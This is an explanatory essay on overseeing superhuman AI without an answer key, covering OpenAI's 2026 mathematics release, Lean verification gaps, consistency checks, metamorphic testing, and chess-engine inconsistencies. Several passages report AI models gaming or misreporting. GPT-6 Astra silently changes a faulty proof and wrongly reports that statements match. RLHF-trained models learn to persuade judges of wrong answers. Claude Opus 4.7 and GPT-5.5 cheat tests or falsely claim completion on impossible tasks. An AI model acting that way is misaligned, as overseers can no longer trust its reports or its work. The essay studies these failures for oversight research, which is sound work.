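# Scalable oversight without an answer key: finding the failures of superhuman AI by searching for revealing questions

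## Why the answers of a superhuman system cannot simply be marked

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor could not produce, or fully check, unaided. Developers usually test a language model on questions to which somebody already knows the answers. They mark its responses against an answer key, which is a trusted record of correct answers, also called labels. The usual ways of training a model rely on the same record, or on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Both testing and training in these ways become unreliable once the model is better at the work than anyone available to mark it.

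The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anybody knows it, so it can exist without an answer key. For example, an open conjecture in number theory is already true or false, but no answer key records which.

The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. If there is an answer key, the judge only has to compare the response with it. Otherwise the judge needs some other reason to call an answer wrong, and one proposal is to get that reason by choosing the questions well. An examiner (a person, a program or another model) looks for a revealing question, which is a question or set of questions whose answers expose an error that the examiner can recognise without a key. For example, a detective can ask two suspects, in separate rooms, what they ate together the night before. If their answers conflict, the detective knows that at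 least one is wrong, even without knowing what they ate. Elicitation is the broader term for searching for inputs that make a model show a given behaviour or failure, and the system under examination is called the subject model.

### Checking is often easier than producing

Much of the hope for overseeing stronger systems rests on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2,021 takes a while with a pencil, but confirming that 43 × 47 works takes seconds. A weak judge can therefore check a strong solver's answer, provided it comes with something the judge can verify alone. If this were true of every problem, the lack of an answer key would hardly matter, because the judge could check each answer as it came in.

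Multiplication is easy to mark because the check is short, mechanical and complete. A hundred-page proof in a specialised field is long, and reading it takes judgement. A forecast has no steps to verify, so anyone who wants to check a probability for next year's election has to redo the forecasting. For plenty of other useful work, such as deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing, experts do not agree on what the check would be.

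Checking is also asymmetric, because one wrong line invalidates a proof, but certifying the proof requires checking every line. An examiner may therefore be able to show that some answers are wrong long before being able to show that any answer is right, and revealing questions rely on this difference.

### Four situations in one release of mathematics

Without an answer key, how well a system's answers can be marked depends on what other checks are available. A machine can check some answers immediately, such as formal proofs. Other answers can be checked against real outcomes, but only later or in aggregate. A forecast may not be checkable until next year, and a chess engine's results over a thousand games show its strength but not whether a particular move was right. Sometimes nobody can check any single answer, but anybody can test whether the answers are consistent with each other. If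 a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. And sometimes people can judge an answer only by how convincing it looks.

A single event in 2026 involved all four. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

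The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published from an unreleased model were easier to produce than they are for humans to check. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, points out in Information Age (2026) that referees can take years to check a long technical paper.

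#### What a machine can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can verify every step. OpenAI had its model write a Lean certificate for every result in an earlier batch, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October it did so for only some results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, and Lee relays a company count of 300, which is 42% of 722. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster that had no Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean works as intended, since an argument broken by a sign error should not compile.

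A Lean certificate is the closest thing research mathematics has to an answer key, but it verifies the Lean code, not the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They started with a true theorem, that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$, and a faulty proof that relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. They asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write that proof in Lean. The model replaced the factorisation with the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without flagging the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the written one was still wrong.

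A revealing question for the same example is what value each expression takes at $x = 0$. The polynomial gives 1 and the claimed factorisation gives −1, and someone who has never factorised a cubic can see that they cannot both be right.

A formal statement can also differ from the claim it is meant to express. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 201 theorems from the Lean projects in OpenAI's collection. For one of them, the manuscript claims that a certain kind of two-dimensional complex exists (a complex is a shape glued together from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives). The Lean theorem does not require the complex to be two-dimensional, so Lean certified a weaker claim. OpenAI's notes on the project disclose the omission, but when Shen and colleagues had Astra review the project with access to all its files, it reported that the formal and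 informal statements matched.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. Their theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often translations fail in practice. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole research papers into Lean, four experts compared 494 translated items with the 20 papers they came from and found 473 faithful. Lean had accepted the code containing all 21 failures.

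People also make mistakes when translating theorems into formal language. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians formalised and reviewed the main statements of 50 papers by hand. Later audits by AI models found mistakes in the formalisations of 11 of the papers. So even in the best case, where a machine checks every step, somebody still has to judge whether it checked the right statement.

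#### What time and totals can check

Mathematicians will eventually mark many of the remaining manuscripts by refereeing them, building on them or refuting them. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His estimate is about the whole collection, so it gives only a rough prior for any one manuscript.

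The totals are incomplete. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked the company to publish the ones the model failed to solve. Without the failed attempts, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often the model presents an incorrect proof.

thezvi argues that the model's own verification must be pretty good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. On 29 November, nearly eight weeks after the release, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. The strength of this evidence depends on how much people have read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, looked at thirty manuscripts near his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credited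 an internal audit with catching the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

#### What relations between answers can check

An outsider could check some of the manuscripts against each other without settling whether any theorem is true. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into families, which can include a main result along with its consequences or an alternative proof. If a consequence in one manuscript contradicted a result in another, a reader could tell that at least one of them was wrong without knowing which.

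Bastounis and colleagues used a relation of this kind on an earlier OpenAI result, the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow announced on 8 September. That proof came as a written paper and as Lean code, and they asked Astra to compare one lemma across the two versions. In under four minutes, it reported that the paper requires $m + 4$ derivatives of the input to control $m$ derivatives of a certain solution, while the Lean code requires $m + 5$. The two versions sum different series to reach their bounds. Nobody had to know whether the lemma is true in order to ask the question or understand the answer.

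The theorem may still be true despite the mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI suggests its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the comparison removed a reason to trust the written paper.

The three withdrawn manuscripts show the opposite weakness. They were consistent with one another, but two of them depended on a construction that the sign error had broken, and all three failed together. A reader who checked only their consistency could have been falsely reassured.

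#### When only the look of the answer is left

That leaves the manuscripts that have no Lean proof, that no expert has worked through, and that no closely related work contradicts. Readers judge these by impression. A colleague of Lee's found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Lee consulted GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, whose reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination".

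None of this is much evidence for or against truth. The 166-page Navier–Stokes paper is also miserable to read, but the mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe it is technically correct.

Outsiders have had even less information since then. On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results but released the model's output for only two. The other is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists is withholding the proof until they are convinced it is correct. On 29 October, at a meeting at the Royal Society in London, many mathematicians criticised the secrecy, which they say makes needless errors more likely.

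### What training does with unreliable marks

A judge who goes by appearances will make mistakes. These mistakes do more damage than a wrong ranking of models, because developers also train on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

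A little arithmetic shows where that can lead. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct, $a$ the rate at which judges approve correct answers and $b$ the rate at which they approve wrong ones. The approval rate is

$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

Training can raise the approval rate by raising $p$, so that the system gets better at the task, or by raising $b$, so that its wrong answers become more persuasive. Suppose $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. Judges approve 60% of answers, and a quarter of the approved answers are wrong. If $b$ doubles to 0.6 and nothing else changes, approval rises to 75%, but 40% of the approved answers are wrong. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether $p$ or $b$ has risen. On hard tasks, where $p is hard to raise, raising $b$ may be easier.

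In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to convince people that wrong answers are right. They trained language models with a standard RLHF pipeline, without instructing them to mislead, on two tasks: answering questions about long passages (the QuALITY dataset) and writing programs (the APPS dataset). They then gave human subjects three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and compared their verdicts with an answer key. RLHF made the models better at convincing the subjects but no better at the tasks. The rate at which subjects accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

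The subjects would have caught more errors with more time, and the models are now old. Still, Wen and colleagues could see the effect only because they had an answer key that the subjects lacked. A developer working on tasks with no answer key would have seen only that approval went up.

Newer models show a related gap between claimed and real success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that developers have published about their own systems. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Graders need no separate answer key for these tasks, because every claim of success is false. The figures don't establish human approval as the cause, since automatic tests can reward cheating just as well, so they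 support the general worry more than the specific mechanism that Wen and colleagues studied.

### Tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply the argument to the case where its consequences would be worst. AI companies hope to hand over a growing share of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) to AI agents. The end product would be an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next, stronger agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They set aside the possibility that the agents doing the research are themselves scheming, and claim that even agents working honestly could produce an assessment that looks compelling but is badly wrong.

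The argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, and fuzzy ones, where criteria are unclear. Fuzziness alone is not a problem, since people label photographs of buses reliably even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus. The problem arises with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A developer could reduce random errors by averaging over many judges. But when judges share a blind spot, adding more of them only makes the wrong labels more confident, and training steers the model's remaining errors into that blind spot.

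Every safety assessment includes two such tasks. Researchers cannot let a dangerous system do serious harm to see what it does, so they measure stand-ins, such as its score on honesty tests, and then judge how much the stand-ins show. They also have to combine evidence whose uncertainties are correlated. Suppose ten papers each have a one-in-five chance of being mistaken. Researchers can't tell from the papers themselves whether the mistakes are independent, but this greatly affects the chance that all ten are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, that chance is about one in ten million. If all ten papers rest on one assumption that has a one-in-five chance of being false, it can be as high as one in five.

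Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers face these problems too, but they expect AI-generated research to be worse for several reasons. Training on approval concentrates errors where reviewers do not look. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they make the same mistakes. Agents produce more research than reviewers can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, although this reason seems weaker than the others because bizarre errors can be easy to notice.

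Bowkis and colleagues accept that most fields can work with flawed judgement and correct themselves, as physics did when experiment and a better theory dislodged the luminiferous aether. They deny this for alignment, because there the correcting experiment may be the deployment of a misaligned system. The strength of this argument depends on whether early failures would be small enough to learn from, which the paper does not settle. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

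Its standard example of a crisp task is proving a mathematical result. The October release suggests that only part of this task is crisp. Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must still judge whether that statement means what the manuscript claims.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Developers can train agents on tasks that people can mark and trust the skill to carry over to tasks that people cannot, but confirming that it has carried over requires marks for the second kind of task. Or they can improve the marks through scalable oversight, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones or by having two models debate. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods suffice, because some of the smaller judgements remain fuzzy and no method yet recombines entangled evidence well. They propose testing oversight methods on tasks that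 experts can mark and non-experts cannot. The non-experts would use the method, and the experts' answers would serve as a key that the non-experts never see.

A revealing question would put a failure into a form that a poor judge can recognise, as substituting $x = 0$ does for a bad factorisation, but it would not make the judge any better at recognising good research. It would also expose only one failure, and only if somebody finds the question, whereas an answer key marks every answer, including the right ones. Can a search for revealing questions replace an answer key?

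## How related questions can prove an error without an answer key

A football team cannot win a tournament without first getting through the group stage. Suppose a forecasting model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. You don't need to know anything about the team to see that at least one of these numbers is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this reasoning into a general scheme. Call the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The examiner needs a relation $P$ between questions and a relation $Q$ between answers, both simple enough for a person to verify, such that

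$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The true answers satisfy $Q$ whenever the questions satisfy $P$, so the examiner can detect an error without knowing the true answers. The examiner finds questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that satisfy $P$, puts them to the model $f$, and checks whether $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ satisfy $Q$. If the model's answers don't satisfy $Q$, at least one of them is wrong.

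In the tournament example, $P$ holds because the first event (winning) cannot happen without the second (surviving the group stage), and $Q$ is $y_1 \le y_2$. Choosing the $y$'s takes some care when the answers are probabilities, because the team will either survive or not. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) requires $Q$ to hold both for the actual outcomes and for the forecasts of anyone with an accurate model of the world, including its real randomness. We can use those forecasts as the $y$'s.

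The size of the violation also gives a minimum size for the error. Since $y_1 - y_2 \le 0$,

$$f(x_1) - f(x_2) = (f(x_1) - y_1) + (y_1 - y_2) + (y_2 - f(x_2)) \le |f(x_1) - y_1| + |f(x_2) - y_2|.$$

The left side is 0.1, so the two errors add up to at least ten percentage points, and one of the forecasts is off by at least five.

The violation doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Suppose the model also gives the team a 60% chance of reaching the quarter-finals. Raising the group-stage forecast to 60% would now remove every conflict, so that forecast seems to be the wrong one. But the other two could both be too high. More questions can change which answer seems wrong without proving that any particular answer is.

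### Soundness and completeness

A test is sound if everything it flags is a real error, and complete if it flags every real error. The tournament test is sound because its rule has no exceptions, but it is far from complete. For example, a model passes if it gives a hopeless team a 70% chance of winning and a 90% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions and accept that they will miss errors. Looser rules could catch more, but someone would then have to check whether each flagged case was a real error.

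One violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent on every possible input is usually infeasible. Fluri and colleagues point out that verification is NP-hard even for the simple property that small changes to an input never change the output much, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

Soundness also requires that the model's answers not affect what is true. A published forecast about whether a bank will fail can help bring about the outcome it predicts. Two copies of a model could then give opposite forecasts, each of which would come true if published. Fluri and colleagues say their current scheme doesn't handle such cases.

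### Software without an oracle

Software testers had this problem long before language models. A test oracle is whatever they use to tell whether an output is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) is the classic account. Course slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, describe three kinds of non-testable program. These are programs written to find an answer nobody has, programs that produce too much output to check in practice, and programs whose testers misunderstand what the program should do. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 fit the first two descriptions fairly well.

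Weyuker also observed that testers can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software-testing site, illustrates her remark with the cosine function. If a program returns 4.2 for a cosine, it is wrong, because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

The cosine check uses one output. In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed comparing the outputs of several runs, a method they called metamorphic testing. The tester systematically changes a source input to get a follow-up input, then checks whether the two outputs satisfy the expected relation. For example, negating a number leaves its square unchanged, so a squaring program should return the same output for 12.7 and −12.7. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) emphasizes that once someone has written the relation, a computer can generate any number of tests from it. Meta, NASA and Google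 have used the method.

Fluri and colleagues describe their scheme as a form of metamorphic testing. They apply it to questions whose answers humans don't know, whereas most earlier work on machine learning used it where answers could be found but were hard to get.

A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Chen co-wrote. It need not be a sufficient one. A program meant to square its input would pass the negation test every time if it returned the input's absolute value instead, or if it always returned 0.

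### Program checking and the need for an anchor

For some well-structured problems, computer scientists have worked out how much more than this a set of questions can establish. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a program checker, which examines another program's answer to one input and may call that program on other inputs of its choice. The checker must almost always accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject it if the answer is wrong.

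One of their examples tests whether two networks are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. This can be hard to determine for large networks. Suppose a program reports that networks $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to $G$. If the report was true, a correct program always identifies which network the checker picked. If the report was false, shuffled copies of $G$ and $H$ are indistinguishable, so the program's answer matches the coin only half the time. A false report therefore has a 1/1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. If the program instead reports that the networks *are* isomorphic, the checker uses further calls to the program to build the relabelling piece by piece, then verifies it directly.

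Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld took this further in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990). Their simplest case is a linear function. Take a program $f$ that should multiply by 7 on a clock with 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, so that only the remainder after division by 100 counts. The correct function satisfies

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)$$

for every $x$ and $y$. The tester picks $x$ and $y$ at random, calls the program three times and checks the sum. In the terms of Fluri and colleagues, $P$ is $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $Q$ is $y_3 = y_1 + y_2$.

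Passing this test nearly all the time also tells us about inputs the tester never tried. Let $\delta$ be the share of all pairs that fail. If $\delta < 2/9$, $f$ agrees with a single, exactly linear function on at least a $1 - 2\delta$ share of its inputs. To see why, let $g(x)$ be the most common value of $f(x+r) - f(r)$ over all $r$. Wherever $f(x)$ differs from $g(x)$, the test fails for at least half of the choices of $r$. If they differ on a share $e$ of inputs, then $\delta \ge e/2$, so $e \le 2\delta$. The harder part of the proof, omitted here, shows that $g$ is linear.

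The same expression corrects errors. Suppose the program is right everywhere except at $x = 3$, where it returns 50 instead of 21. For a random $r$, say 40, $f(43) - f(40) = 1 - 80 = -79$, which is position 21 on the clock. Since $r$ and $x + r$ are each equally likely to be any position, a program that rarely errs is probably right at both, even when it is wrong at $x$. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the corrected answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over three independent tries reduces that to about 0.1%.

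But a program that always answers 0 also passes the linearity test, since $0 + 0 = 0$, and so does one that multiplies by 8. The test can only show that the program computes *some* linear function. If that function is the wrong one, self-correction will still recover it.

To exclude these programs, the tester needs to know one correct value independently. Every position on the clock is a sum of 1s, so a linear function satisfies $f(x) = x \cdot f(1)$, and $f(1)$ determines every other value. If the tester knows that $f(1)$ should be 7, only the correct function remains. This value is an anchor, a fact established independently of the subject model and used to distinguish correct answers from ones that are only consistent.

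Even then, asking for $f(1)$ directly is not enough. A program that returns 7 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else gets that question right and fails only about 3% of random linearity tests. The tester should instead check that $f(r+1) - f(r) = 7$ for random $r$, a check that this program fails almost every time.

In AI forecasting, the counterpart of the zero program is a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes three of their ten checks, including the one that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 100%. By my count it passes seven. It fails a check on conditional probabilities, because the chance of $A$ times the chance of $B$ given $A$ must equal the chance of both, and $0.5 \times 0.5$ is not 0.5. However, a forecaster that made up one detailed future and reported it with total certainty would pass all ten.

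One anchor was enough in the clock example because few sets of answers satisfy linearity. Many more sets of forecasts satisfy the laws of probability, including forecasts of imaginary futures, and knowing the winner of one election would rule out very few of them. The random shift doesn't carry over either. It relies on the fact that adding $r$ to a number gives another number of the same kind, but nobody knows how to turn a hard question about geopolitics into two random ones. So the consistency checks used on AI systems keep the soundness of program checking but lose most of its completeness.

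### Putting a price on a contradiction

If a model gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, its answers are inconsistent. Answers of 50% and 51% are also inconsistent, but the difference could be due to rounding or random variation between runs. An examiner who treated both cases alike would have too many trivial failures to sort through.

Paleka and colleagues object to measuring the error by how far the two probabilities' total is from 100%, because this gives the pair (50%, 60%) the same score as (89%, 1%), although the second seems worse. An 89% chance that something happens implies an 11% chance that it doesn't, which is eleven times the stated 1%. They also want a common unit so that they can add up violations of different rules.

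Their arbitrage metric is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model, with its probabilities as the starting prices. If prices were fixed, the bettor could repeat a winning trade forever, so the metric uses a market in which trading moves the price. A bettor who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ receives $\log p - \log p_0$ dollars if the event happens and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't, where the logarithms are natural and a negative amount is a loss.

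Suppose the model gives an event probability $a$ and its negation probability $b$. The bettor moves the prices to $p$ and $1-p$, which are consistent with each other (no inconsistent pair of prices does better). If the event happens, the bettor's total from the two markets is

$$\log p - \log a + \log p - \log(1-b) = 2\log p - \log\big(a(1-b)\big).$$

If it doesn't happen, the total is

$$2\log(1-p) - \log\big(b(1-a)\big).$$

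The first total rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{a(1-b)}}{\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{b(1-a)}},$$

and substituting this into either total gives

$$V(a,b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{b(1-a)}\right).$$

The sum inside the logarithm equals 1 when $a + b = 1$ and is smaller otherwise, so a bettor can guarantee a profit exactly when the two probabilities conflict.

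For the rain forecast, $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$. The square roots are $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.592$ and $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.387$, which add up to 0.979, so $V \approx 0.043$. The bettor moves the price of rain to about 60% and of no rain to about 40%, and makes roughly four cents whether or not it rains.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when $V$ is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two major American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. The rain forecast scores four times the threshold, while (50%, 51%) scores about 0.0001 and passes. The pair (89%, 1%) scores 0.057, more than five times as much as (50%, 60%). The tournament forecasts from the start of this section score 0.0102, so they barely fail.

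Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a judgement call. The profit measures only how badly the answers conflict, not how accurate they are. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain in the middle of the Atacama Desert, the bettor has no guaranteed profit, because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

### Relations in ordinary language are softer

The arguments so far rely on relations that hold exactly, such as $(-x)^2 = x^2$. For language models, the most popular relation is that rephrasing a question should not change the answer, but whether that holds depends on the question and the rephrasing.

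Sometimes the relation is practically exact. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. They asked what geological features glaciers form, and told the model to use only that sentence and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. It wrote "unknown". When they added some stray spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". Spaces don't change the meaning, so one of the answers is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which. They say "unknown" is correct because cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, but "unknown" is still the right answer for a model restricted to that sentence.

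Other changes can affect the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues, for example, say that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change its sentiment. This is reasonable if the model can only answer positive, neutral or negative. But if the model gives a numerical score, "excellent" should probably score higher, and the test would flag a correct answer as an error.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often such false alarms occur in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tests covered answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. On average, 18% of tests ended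 in a violation. They inspected a sample of the violations by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults. The reported figures for this sample vary, but not enough to change the result much. The paper's introduction gives 937 violations and "around 60%", its results section gives 967 and 62%, and Terragni later combined 937 with 62%.

The 60% is also an average over relations, tasks and models, because the researchers sampled at most three violations from each combination, no matter how many it had. The share of all violations that were real could therefore be different. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so choosing relations carefully matters a great deal.

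The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. In one test, a program meant to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" changed "capital" to "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The researchers used a second, smaller language model to score whether two answers meant the same thing, and it often failed to match "unknown" with other phrases that mean the same. False alarms can also occur when a question has several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer first and the other later has not made a mistake.

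These tests also missed many errors. The researchers had an answer key for the original questions, which they used only for comparison. In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. So the tests flagged only a little over a quarter of the cases where the original answer was wrong. This estimate is rough because free-text answers were compared with the key using the same similarity score. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the altered question wrong. An answer key for the original questions would not have revealed those errors.

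Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating each test and checking the results statistically. This deals with random variation but doesn't correct an unsound relation. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times. They found that 21% of the violations they had judged to be real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input. If a change alters the meaning of a question, a good model will answer the changed question differently from the original in every run.

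I expect current models to violate these relations less often than GPT-4 and its contemporaries did, which would make false alarms a bigger problem for the examiner. If the averages are right, 18 out of 100 tests end in a violation, of which about 11 are real faults and 7 are false alarms. If a better model makes a tenth as many real mistakes and the false alarms stay the same, only about one violation in seven is real. This is a pessimistic case, because better tools for rewriting questions and comparing answers would reduce the false alarms. But the examiner of a superhuman model will be looking for rare errors, and even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber them.

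One remedy is to compare something more exact than text, as some of the 93 studies in the survey by Zheng and colleagues do. One study rephrases a request for a database query, runs both resulting queries and compares what they return. Another, *ReliabilityBench*, checks that AI agents leave their environment in the same final state, however they describe what they did. A third looks for wasted effort by robots and other embodied agents. If a changed version of the task leads the agent to a route that takes less effort than its original plan, the original plan was not the best one.

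Exact comparison shows whether the outputs match, but the examiner still has to construct the inputs correctly. The survey reports that many publicly shared code transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour accidentally change it, even though "same behaviour" has a precise meaning in programming.

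## What consistency tests found in chess engines, forecasters and legal models

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues wanted to know whether consistency checks find errors in a system that is already superhuman. Chess was a natural first test. The best engines play far better than any person, so nobody can grade an engine's evaluation of a single position. But an examiner can change a position without any risk of accidentally changing its meaning. For example, if neither side has pawns or the right to castle, rotating the board by 180 degrees leaves the game unchanged. The engine's evaluation is a number, so it is easy to compare before and after the change.

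### Chess engines

They examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). Leela reaches its rating by searching through possible continuations, and by default they let it look at 400 positions, called nodes, per search. Four changes to a position should leave the rating alone, except that its sign flips when a move passes the turn to the other player:

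- rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns and no castling rights
- giving White the set-up that Black had, and the reverse
- playing a forced move, when only one move is legal
- playing the move that Leela itself recommends, because the rating already assumes best play.

Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random boards with eight pieces each for the rotation and reflection checks. They took 400,000 middle-game positions from a database of master-level games for the other checks. The table shows how often Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

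| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time. But on about 180 of the rotated or reflected boards, its rating differed by more than 0.5 from its rating of the original board, even though the two positions have the same true value. At least one rating in each of those pairs must be off by more than 0.25, and a beginner could recognise every one of these failures.

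Some of the errors would have mattered in play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allows White to checkmate.

A stronger engine makes fewer such errors, but they decline slowly. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with eight times as much search (3,200 nodes instead of 400), failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the failures fall along a nearly straight line. If the line continued, cutting the number of differences above 0.25 to a tenth would take roughly 13 times as much search, and cutting the number above 0.05 to a tenth would take nearly 80 times as much.

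Random sampling becomes a poor way to find failures as they become rarer. An examiner can instead search for them by using the size of each contradiction as a score, which doesn't require an answer key. Fluri and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm. It started from 1,000 random pawnless boards and measured how much rotating each one by 180 degrees changed Leela's rating. It then kept the boards with the largest changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, made small random alterations and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting over.

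They gave the algorithm and a random search 50,000 boards each, with Leela at 1,600 nodes. The algorithm found differences above 0.75 on 0.09% of its boards, nine times the 0.01% for random sampling. The exact ratio means little because 0.01% of 50,000 is only five boards, but two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%, so the advantage looks real. The algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling did (8.9% against 15.0% above 0.05), but that matters little to an examiner looking for blunders.

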